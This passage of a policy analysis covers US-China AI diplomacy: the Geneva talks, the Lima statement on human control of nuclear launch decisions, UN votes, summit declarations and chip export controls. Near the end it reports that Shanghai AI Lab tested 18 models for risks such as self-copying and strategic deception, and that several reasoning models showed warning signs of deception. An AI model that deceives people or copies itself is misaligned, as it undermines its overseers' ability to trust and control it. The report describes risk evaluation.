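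The Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs, called for the United Nations to play the leading role in governing AI and recorded a "stern stance" against American restrictions. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) observed that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. The Chinese text also recorded a little common ground. Both sides recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, and both reaffirmed what their leaders had agreed near San Francisco, which each government had described differently.

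Four people who were in the room were blunter, telling the Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes but the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan's explanation was that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They had some reason for suspicion, since Washington was limiting China's access to chips at the time and openly said it wanted to keep its lead.

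### Technicians and diplomats

The usual explanation is the mismatch of delegates that MacCarthy and Schonander describe. Singer (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans had come to discuss the most extreme risks and the Chinese to get the export controls lifted. An opinion piece on Project Syndicate attributes the American choice to Washington's preference for discussing concrete risks that the government can manage directly. The Chinese delegation, however, considered those risks theoretical.

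This explanation is slightly oversimplified. Yang Tao was a diplomat, but his delegation included the regulator that writes China's chatbot rules and the ministry that had represented China at Bletchley. Chhabra and Center held policy posts themselves. The delegations differed at least as much in their instructions as in their expertise. Hass, who called the meeting "shambolic", blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda and goals. Better preparation might have exposed the disagreement earlier but would not have resolved it, because the Chinese had come to complain about chips, which the Americans had refused to negotiate.

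The choice of Yang also suggests that Beijing treated Geneva as one more meeting about its troubled relationship with Washington. As Geopolitechs pointed out, he came from the department that handles relations with the United States, and the ministry's arms control department did not lead the team. When China held AI talks with Britain a year later, the head of the arms control department co-chaired them.

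American officials disagree about whether the Chinese indifference was real. Sullivan thinks it mostly was. In his view, Chinese leaders were, and still are, less focused than the Americans on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at any intellectual task), so loss of control seemed to them to have little to do with how China was using AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts Chinese claims of having no interest in such systems and not knowing their risks. He says Chinese technologists watch American AI closely. Both could be right if the technologists understood the danger and the diplomats had orders to discuss other subjects.

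In a "chips for safety" bargain, Washington would relax its chip controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Singer says that the United States rejected such bargains in 2024 and should reject them again. The exchange would have been very unequal, because outsiders can count shipped chips but nobody had a good way to check a promise about how a Chinese laboratory trained its models. A laboratory that broke the promise would still have the chips.

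### Extreme risks or military uses

Later writers disagree about what the Geneva talks focused on. Singer describes them as centred on extreme risks, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander write that they focused on military applications of AI.

The evidence from the time supports Singer. Both governments described the subject as the risks of AI and how to manage them. Neither mentioned weapons or listed a defence ministry among its delegates. American officials briefing reporters compared the talks with civilian efforts such as the Bletchley Declaration and Biden's executive order on AI. They did not mention their own campaign for responsible military use of AI, which 53 countries had joined but China had not. The four attendees remembered an argument about runaway AI and export controls. Asia Financial, drawing on Reuters, reported that the delegates were not believed to have discussed nuclear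 weapons decisions.

Military AI may still have come up, though as an American complaint rather than as the purpose of the meeting. Beforehand, a US official said that China's rapid use of AI, including in its armed forces, often undermined American and allied security, and that the talks would be a chance to raise such concerns.

Sullivan later conceded that the Geneva talks "didn't produce any significant results". He still thought it important that they happened at all, and said the two sides had identified areas of risk that needed more work. The Biden administration did not hold a second round.

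### The sentence agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents on 16 November 2024, at a Pacific summit in Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed", and the rest of the sentence is identical.

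The American readout added that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout left all of this out. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson then included most of it in a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which refers to a "prudent and responsible attitude" towards military AI. China therefore accepted the wider language in public but gave it less prominence.

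The result was strictly a pair of parallel readouts, though Sullivan calls it a joint statement. Their most important sentence matched, as the key promise had in the two governments' lists of 2015. That sentence does not mention AI, but the paragraph around it is about AI in all three texts.

### How a nuclear order is given

The steps from a missile warning to a nuclear launch show how much the sentence covers. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and radars track the missile in flight. Officers judge whether the warning is real. Senior commanders then brief the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, on options that planners prepared long before. If the president chooses one, he identifies himself with a code, and the military sends an encrypted order to crews in missile silos, submarines or aircraft, who check that it is genuine and fire. An intercontinental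 missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine much less, so the president might have only a few minutes to decide.

China publishes far less about its system. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, controls the weapons. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which gave its leaders more time to think. The Pentagon expects China to keep much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030, which may leave them less time.

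AI could take on work at every one of these steps, and the Lima sentence clearly applies to only one.

| Step | What an AI system might do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Combine satellite and radar data and judge whether an attack has begun | No |
| Advice | Choose targets, rank the options and estimate how long the leader has | No |
| Decision | Order a launch without asking anyone | Yes |
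| Delegated launch | Carry out an order that a leader gave in advance, once certain conditions are met | Unclear |
| Transmission | Send the order to the crews and change targets during a war | Probably not |

Early warning is the most worrying omission. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. A government could replace an officer like Petrov with software and still keep to the Lima sentence, as long as a person made the final decision. But that person would have only a few minutes to question the software's high-confidence assessment, and perhaps nobody nearby who could explain how the software had reached it.

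Advice from software raises a similar problem. A leader who chooses between three options formally controls the decision, but software that drew up the options and predicted their results would have done much to shape the decision.

Governments have delegated nuclear decisions before. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. That arrangement would satisfy the Lima sentence because the commanders were human. The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch orders to its surviving missiles if an attack destroyed the leadership. Accounts differ on how much of the process needed a human operator. The Lima sentence does not specify when the human decision must take place, so a government with a fully automatic version of Perimeter could argue that its leader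 had made the decision by switching the system on.

The Pentagon had already made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. That wording would cover early warning and advice before a decision, as well as the steps after it. Perhaps the Americans asked Beijing for something closer to this and settled for less.

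### Why it took more than a year

Sullivan had sought such a commitment since well before Woodside. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reports that in a June 2023 speech he proposed a global accord under which AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human involved in the decision. The State Department pressed China and Russia to match American declarations on the subject. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) describes the negotiation, which he says took more than a year. The Geneva talks apparently did not deal with the nuclear question, so most of the negotiation must have taken place elsewhere.

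Washington also wanted to get China talking about nuclear weapons at all. The two countries had resumed arms talks in November 2023, but the talks soon stalled. The Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, compared with about 1,770 that the United States already had deployed. China had good reason to avoid discussing numbers because its arsenal was smaller. A sentence about human control was an easier place to begin because it did not require China to disclose or limit anything.

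Even so, Beijing hesitated. Sullivan attributes this to a general suspicion of American proposals to reduce risk and to the attitude of Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies. By agreeing with Washington, China would show that it differed from Moscow. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused, at a summit in Seoul, to sign a text that called for keeping AI out of nuclear launches. Asked what had changed, he replied only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," and said that now they did, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

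Timing may be part of the answer, since Donald Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier. Shen Dingli, an international relations scholar in Shanghai, told reporters that China did not want turmoil in the relationship before Trump took office. An agreement with Biden helped to keep the relationship calm, and he would soon be out of office and unable to ask for the next step.

### What the sentence was worth

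Supporters of the Lima sentence stress that it was new. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never made such a statement, and the two governments had never taken a common position on AI and nuclear arms. Sullivan argued that the two countries faced a long-term danger if they could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in these fields, and that they had to start with basic principles.

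As described earlier, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side announced a policy it would have followed anyway. Sullivan partly agreed. He told reporters in Lima that nobody had been about to hand control of nuclear weapons to an AI system and that he saw no imminent risk of it.

The disagreement is partly about the sentence's purpose. As a limit on conduct, it does poorly against the working standard. Both governments published the same commitment, and a fully automatic launch system would break it. But there is no sign that either government wanted such a system, and outsiders could not detect one if it existed, because a system that advises a leader and one that replaces him may differ by a few lines of secret software.

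The statement looks somewhat better as diplomacy. A text that required nothing of Beijing should not have taken a year to negotiate, unless Beijing wasn't interested. If Sullivan is right about Russia, China accepted a slight strain on its most important partnership to agree with the United States.

The sentence was also meant to lead to further work, but early results in that respect were poor. Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance the next administration would carry the agreement forward. He urged Trump's team to continue the AI dialogue and found they "didn't seem particularly interested".

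### Votes at the United Nations

Both governments soon had a chance to support a similar position in front of other countries. For a time they seemed to be growing closer at the UN. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI in general. That November, a UN committee voted 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions, for a text on military AI that warned of arms races and miscalculation. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the UN's list of abstainers included neither the United States nor China.

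On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

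The resolution was a different kind of text from the Lima statement, so the two governments' responses to it do not necessarily mean that they had gone back on what they said there. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, which no nuclear-armed state is keen to endorse. It also covers the whole command system, including parts that the Lima sentence omits. A government could sincerely want a human to make the final decision and still want to use AI for early warning without answering to the General Assembly about it.

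The American vote was also part of a wider change of policy under Trump. On the same day, the United States opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 to 5, although it had not opposed the committee's text on that subject a year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American objection that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". That objection is to the UN as a regulator, and does not settle whether Washington would make the same promise to Beijing alone.

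Analysts expect little from the nuclear resolution in the short term. RSIS, a Singaporean research school, values it mainly as a setting for further discussion. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes it as a cautious step hampered by rivalry between the great powers and by the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

That divide was still clear in December 2026, when 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their arsenals under full human control. The United States, China and every other nuclear-armed state stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu-language report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

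## Who signed at the other AI summits, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China both appear to have attended seven large international meetings on AI between February 2023 and February 2026. Four belonged to the series that Britain started at Bletchley Park, which continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The other three were about military AI and belonged to a separate series, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The record of all seven helps to test the four explanations of why the two governments went to Bletchley: that their fears had converged, or that they wanted to please the host, gain status or learn what others thought.

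| Event | Delegations | Text | US signed | China signed | Reason given for not signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | US: Bonnie Jenkins, under secretary of state. China: Tan Jian, ambassador | Call to Action | Yes | Yes | |
| Seoul, May 2024 (civil) | US: at leaders' and ministers' sessions. China: reportedly present | Seoul Declaration; Ministerial Statement | Yes, both | No, neither | None known |
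| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | US: government delegation. China: Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of arms control at the foreign ministry | Blueprint for Action | Yes | No | None |
| Paris, February 2025 (civil) | US: Vice-President JD Vance. China: Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | No | Yes | Reported US objection to "inclusive and sustainable" |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | Both reportedly among 85 states | Pathways to Action | No | No | None from either |
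| New Delhi, February 2026 (civil) | US: Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser. China: government delegation | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | Yes | Yes | |

Press accounts of these meetings are often wrong about who signed. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters that China had not endorsed the text from either of the earlier military conferences. But China did endorse the one from The Hague, as Sterling (2023) reported, also for Reuters, in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*.

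The totals also change, because governments can join after a summit ends. The A Coruña text had 35 endorsements on the summit's last day, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45. The New Delhi text was endorsed by 86 countries and two international organisations, according to The National's *New global AI declaration 86 countries including UAE back framework in India* (2026), though several headlines gave the total as 88 countries. The Indian government later counted 91 endorsers in all.

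### China's absence from the Seoul lists

The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 produced two government texts. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the leaders' text, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Apart from Singapore, the countries on the list are the United States and its allies; neither China nor India is included. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the summits had a wide track that included China and a narrow one for American allies. The leaders' text belonged to the narrow track, so it is misleading for *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) to say that China "refrained from signing" it, as if Beijing had turned down an offer.

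The ministers' text from the next day is better evidence. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, so China could have signed without appearing to join an American bloc. China was probably at the meeting. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) reports that the same 28 participants came to Seoul as to Bletchley. That can't be exactly right, because Mexico and New Zealand signed only in Seoul, but it does suggest that China attended and chose not to sign.

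### Three texts on military AI

The United States and China endorsed the same text on military AI almost nine months before Bletchley. In The Hague, 80 states attended a closed government meeting and 57 endorsed the resulting Call to Action, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The organisers had not invited Russia. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the text.

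The mild wording of REAIM (2023) helps explain how Washington and Beijing could both sign it. In its 25 points, signatories mostly "recognise", "acknowledge" or "invite", and the word "weapon" never appears. The firmest promise is that they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with AI. One sentence warns both that premature adoption of military AI may cause inadvertent harm and that slow adoption may put a country at a military disadvantage, so it could be quoted in favour of going faster or slower. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, complained to Sterling that states could develop whatever they liked as long as they could call it responsible.

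At the same conference, Jenkins launched a more demanding text, an American declaration with 12 guidelines. They call for legal reviews and for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, among other things. By the end of 2024 the declaration had 58 supporters, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). China was not among them, though it had endorsed the conference's other text, which required almost nothing. Tan told the conference that countries should oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and work through the United Nations. Beijing may have objected more to who wrote the guidelines than to what they required.

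The Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported in Seoul in September 2024, was more specific. Its fifth point calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons (REAIM, 2024), which is nearly the Pentagon's wording of 2022. China did not support the Blueprint. Two months later, in Lima, it accepted human control over only the decision to use nuclear weapons. This difference in wording is the best clue to what Beijing disliked in Seoul, though the Blueprint contained other irritants. It mentions the American declaration favourably, among other initiatives. It also calls for keeping military AI away from "irresponsible actors", a phrase that could be used to defend export controls, although the same point protects access to AI for civilian purposes.

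These are guesses, because China did not explain its refusal. It was among about 30 governments that sent a representative but did not back the text (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). The next day, China's foreign ministry spokesperson said that the delegation had presented China's principles and that other parties had received them well (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Global Times accused foreign media of having "hyped" the refusal, but gave no reason for it either (*Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit*, 2024).

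According to the same article, Ma, who led the delegation, urged the major powers to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. China rejected the conference's text but used the conference to promote this language, and the United States adopted nearly the same phrase two months later in its readout from Lima.

The venue also mattered. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored the Blueprint, also sponsored that November's UN resolution on military AI. China was willing to let the resolution go through two months after declining the Blueprint on the same subject.

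In A Coruña, neither government endorsed the outcome document. The text (REAIM, 2026) opens with the benefits of military AI, such as keeping personnel out of danger. Its principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and sharing information on national oversight where security allows. According to RSIS, it leaves out a recommendation from the summit series' own expert commission for a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use. If the nuclear sentence had been China's only objection in Seoul, China should have found the A Coruña text acceptable. Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, endorsed it.

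The American refusal was the real change, because the United States had endorsed the two earlier texts. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would be safer if all of them accepted limits but fears being the only one to do so. This could explain why the two strongest military powers refused, but they faced the same dilemma in 2023 and both signed. The change of president is a simpler explanation for the American refusal. The Trump administration's decision in Spain was consistent with its votes two months earlier against two UN resolutions on military AI.

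### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 is the only one of the seven at which China signed and the United States refused. Britain also refused. ANI, an Indian news agency, counted 58 countries as signatories, plus the European Union and the African Union. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI. It promotes open models and the UN's development goals. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that it also favours avoiding market concentration.

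*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the American and British refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable". In Washington at the time, those words suggested the diversity and climate policies that the new administration was dismantling. Vance gave the fullest statement of the American position in his speech at the summit, three weeks after taking office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, objected to European rules that burdened American companies, and said AI must stay free of ideological bias. He also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments, plainly meaning China.

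Vance's argument was at least relevant to European law, but it was weak against the Paris statement, which regulated nothing. It makes more sense if he believed that vague declarations lead to rules, as they sometimes do. The statement's passage on market concentration was also more awkward for the United States, whose companies dominated the market, than for China.

China could sign without changing course. Chinese laboratories were already releasing open models, and Xi's 2023 initiative had called for helping developing countries. The American refusal also let China appear to be the cooperative power, which supports the status explanation.

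Britain refused to sign for different reasons. The United States was worried about too much control, whereas the British government said that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A country's absence from the list of signatories therefore doesn't show what it objected to.

A year later, with Trump still president, the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China, Britain, Russia and Iran. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the document came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it, with both American and Chinese endorsements.

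The New Delhi declaration left out some of what Washington had disliked in Paris. Millennium Post's *AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with adoption of New Delhi declaration* (2026) lists its seven headings, none of which mentions safety or sustainability. They include "secure and trusted AI", "economic growth & social good" and "resilient, efficient & innovative AI systems". The text stresses respect for national sovereignty, and its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could endorse the declaration without contradicting that position because the text did not establish any global governance.

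Changes of wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Fortune describes the principles as inclusive and human-centric, and the first heading is about democratising AI resources, which is not obviously more to the Trump administration's taste than "inclusive and sustainable". The United States may have wanted to oblige India, or no longer felt the need to make a point, as it might have in Paris three weeks into the new presidency. Whatever the reason, the New Delhi text does no better than Bletchley against the working standard. It gives less prominence to danger than the Bletchley text, which contained a warning of "catastrophic" harm 27 months earlier, and sets out a programme for spreading the benefits of AI.

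### Two resolutions, a panel and a dialogue

The United States and China cooperated best at the United Nations, for a few months in 2024, when they co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote. The first, on 21 March, was an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It asks states to protect human rights throughout an AI system's life and not to use systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The second, on 1 July, was a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

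Both resolutions are non-binding and leave out military AI. China accepted language on human rights that it might have resisted in a treaty. The United States accepted a call for an open, fair and "non-discriminatory" business environment, which China could quote against export controls. The two rivals agreed because both were competing for the votes of the developing countries that make up most of the Assembly, and neither wanted to be the power that voted against helping them.

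In September 2024, China held a meeting with Zambia on the margins of the Assembly and announced a plan for building AI capacity abroad, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on September 26, 2024* (2024). Representatives of about 100 states have taken part in a group of friends that supports this work. The United States, by contrast, refused to sign the Paris statement, reportedly in part over the word "sustainable", eleven months after leading a resolution with "sustainable development" in its title.

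The US and Chinese governments openly disagreed over the UN's new AI institutions. In September 2024 world leaders agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern it, and in August 2025 a General Assembly resolution set the terms for both. Neither body can make rules. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, scientists and civil society, and the Assembly scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026.

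The United States let the August resolution pass without a vote. A month later Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China voted in favour, although it is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

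The American objection is hard to justify as a criticism of the panel itself, which has less power than a committee of a national academy, but it is more reasonable as a worry about what the panel could lead to. Every country has one vote in the Assembly, and most countries do not build frontier models. The United States, which has the strongest AI industry, therefore has the most to lose if a majority begins to set the rules. China has more to gain because it is behind in AI and has many friends in the Assembly. Each government's position on the UN thus follows from its place in the competition, and is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is.

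About a week after voting against the panel, the United States endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. The Trump administration will apparently endorse general principles as long as they don't come with a standing body.

### What attendance predicts

Both governments seem to have attended all seven meetings, so attendance alone cannot explain why they signed at some and not at others. China signed four times and the United States five. Both signed at The Hague, Bletchley and New Delhi, neither signed in A Coruña, and only one signed at each of the other three meetings.

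The record shows no evidence that either government signs, or refuses to sign, because the other does. If each had signed at its own rate regardless of the other, we would expect both to sign at 4 × 5 ÷ 7, or about 2.9, of the seven meetings, and would expect about 0.9 meetings at which neither signed. In fact, both signed at three, and there was one at which neither signed. With only seven meetings, though, this comparison could miss a fairly strong link.

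The two governments are not unusually reluctant to endorse summit texts, either. At The Hague, 71 per cent of the participating states endorsed the text. About two-thirds did so in Seoul, and just over half in A Coruña, even with the late additions. States commonly attend a conference without endorsing its text, and reporters who treat this as a snub often read too much into it.

A text's subject and the US president at the time are better guides to who signed. China signed three of the four civil texts but only one of the three military ones. The Biden administration signed all four texts put to it, and the Trump administration has signed one of three. Convergence is therefore a poor general explanation, because if a shared fear of AI had driven the American signatures, they should not have depended so heavily on an election. The wish to please a host explains the record a little better,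 but China refused the Seoul military conference's text even though the Netherlands helped to run the conference.

A desire for status fits China's record best. China attended every meeting, publicised Xi's initiative, preferred the UN, and avoided texts that credited American ones. It also seems to have attended the Seoul military conference partly to learn, because it sent an arms control specialist and signed nothing. But it worked hard to promote its own principles, which a delegation that came only to listen would not have done.

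Signing has been a poor guide to what happens next. China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and declined its successor 19 months later, but its most notable commitment on military AI, the Lima sentence, came after that refusal. Company promises have been easier to check. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish frameworks defining the thresholds at which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Twenty companies eventually signed, including Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI from China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies. Governments cannot be tested in the same way, because the texts they signed contain almost nothing to follow up.

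Because these texts demand little, a refusal is usually more informative than a signature. A government may sign out of conviction or mere politeness, but one that refuses objects strongly enough to do so publicly. The American refusal in Paris pointed to a real difference over regulation, and the Chinese refusal in Seoul to one over AI in nuclear command. This inference is tentative, since it rests on a handful of cases that are not independent. A single election changed the American record, and China's refusals on military AI may all reflect one decision in Beijing.

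## How AI returned to the leaders' agenda, January 2025 to May 2026

After Geneva, the two governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years. They had planned a second round, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), but it dropped off the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration treated AI as a race to win, and that spring the two countries fought a trade war with tariffs above 100 per cent. Trump and Xi Jinping paused the trade war in October. AI returned to their agenda in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. By then an American company had announced a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company would not release it to the public.

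### Two plans in one week

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In an opening passage, Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Most of the plan's 90 or so measures would cut regulation, speed up the construction of data centres and power supplies, or help American companies sell allies a full package of chips, models and software. The plan also aims to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI, and it does not propose talks with Beijing.

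The plan did address some dangers. It called for agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to fund research on controlling AI systems. The US AI Safety Institute, which Gina Raimondo had announced at Bletchley, had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan assigned this centre to evaluate Chinese models, partly for how closely their answers followed the Communist Party's line.

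Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a rival plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points develop the initiative Xi launched before Bletchley. They favour the United Nations, open models and help for developing countries, and call for common ways of testing AI systems for risk. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Xi recommended it to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, two days after Trump flew home, and China launched it in 2026. At that year's Shanghai conference, in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

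Washington wanted other countries to buy American AI, and Beijing wanted them to join an organisation based in China. Neither government needed the other's agreement to pursue its goal, which helps to explain why neither hurried to arrange a second round of the Geneva talks.

### Chip controls from 2022 to the H200

The Geneva talks had stalled partly over export controls, so the prospects for a new dialogue depended on what happened to them.

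In October 2022 the US Commerce Department cut China off from the most powerful graphics processors, the chips that companies use to train large models. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded with chips for China that had the same computing performance but exchanged data more slowly. The department stopped those sales in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20.

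Washington also restricted the machines that make chips. According to Asia Times, Washington barred the Dutch company ASML in 2019 from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and extended the ban to some older types in 2023. Chinese firms bought second-hand machines, imported Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies, and trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

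Trump first tightened controls on chip exports to China, then loosened them. In April 2025 his administration began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which halted sales, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $8 billion in one quarter. By August the administration was willing to license the H20 in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip, though not its most advanced. Under rules from January 2026, the US government takes a share of the H200 revenue, and the chips must go through the United States for testing before they reach China. According to Fudan University, each approved customer could reportedly buy up to 75,000 H200s.

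Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters that by mid-May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. CSIS attributes the delay to Communist Party restrictions on purchases. The Fudan researchers put more blame on the American conditions. They argue that a chip that has passed through American hands could come back with a backdoor, and that sharing the revenue would amount to accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain.

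These explanations are compatible. Beijing had also been slow to take up earlier offers. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a disagreement within the Chinese system. The leading AI companies wanted the computing power, while security officials would accept American chips only for a short time, until Chinese ones could replace them. The security officials had a stronger case than in 2022, because Chinese-designed chips made up more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025.

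This stalemate made it easier to talk about safety, because Beijing was now keeping American chips out itself. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that getting the controls eased was no longer one of Beijing's top priorities.

American policy had not softened generally, though. In the weeks before the Beijing summit, the White House science office accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, which costs far less than starting from scratch. A House committee also advanced a bill to align allied countries' controls on chipmaking tools with America's. After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology it could copy and use to overtake the United States. According to Fudan University, Anthropic published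 a report on the day of the leaders' main talks warning that Chinese laboratories could come within a few months of American models by using loopholes in the controls, computing power abroad and distillation.

### Tests for extreme risks in China

At Geneva, Chinese officials had dismissed runaway AI as academic. Fourteen months later, in July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 large language models for this and other extreme risks, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. The tests covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-copying, and strategic deception, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of a hidden aim.

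The lab set a yellow and a red line for each area. A developer should add safeguards and limit access once a model passes the yellow line, and should stop developing or deploying a model that passes the red line. None of the 18 models passed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of them had passed the yellow line. Several models that reason step by step showed warning signs of strategic deception. None had passed the yellow line on cyberattacks, but that result looked out of date within a year.

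Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai results were similar to his own company's. Clark had little reason to flatter the lab, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has campaigned for tighter limits on their access to chips. But he was comparing conclusions, and the Shanghai lab had designed its own tests, so the two organisations might well disagree about how dangerous a model was if they both tested it.

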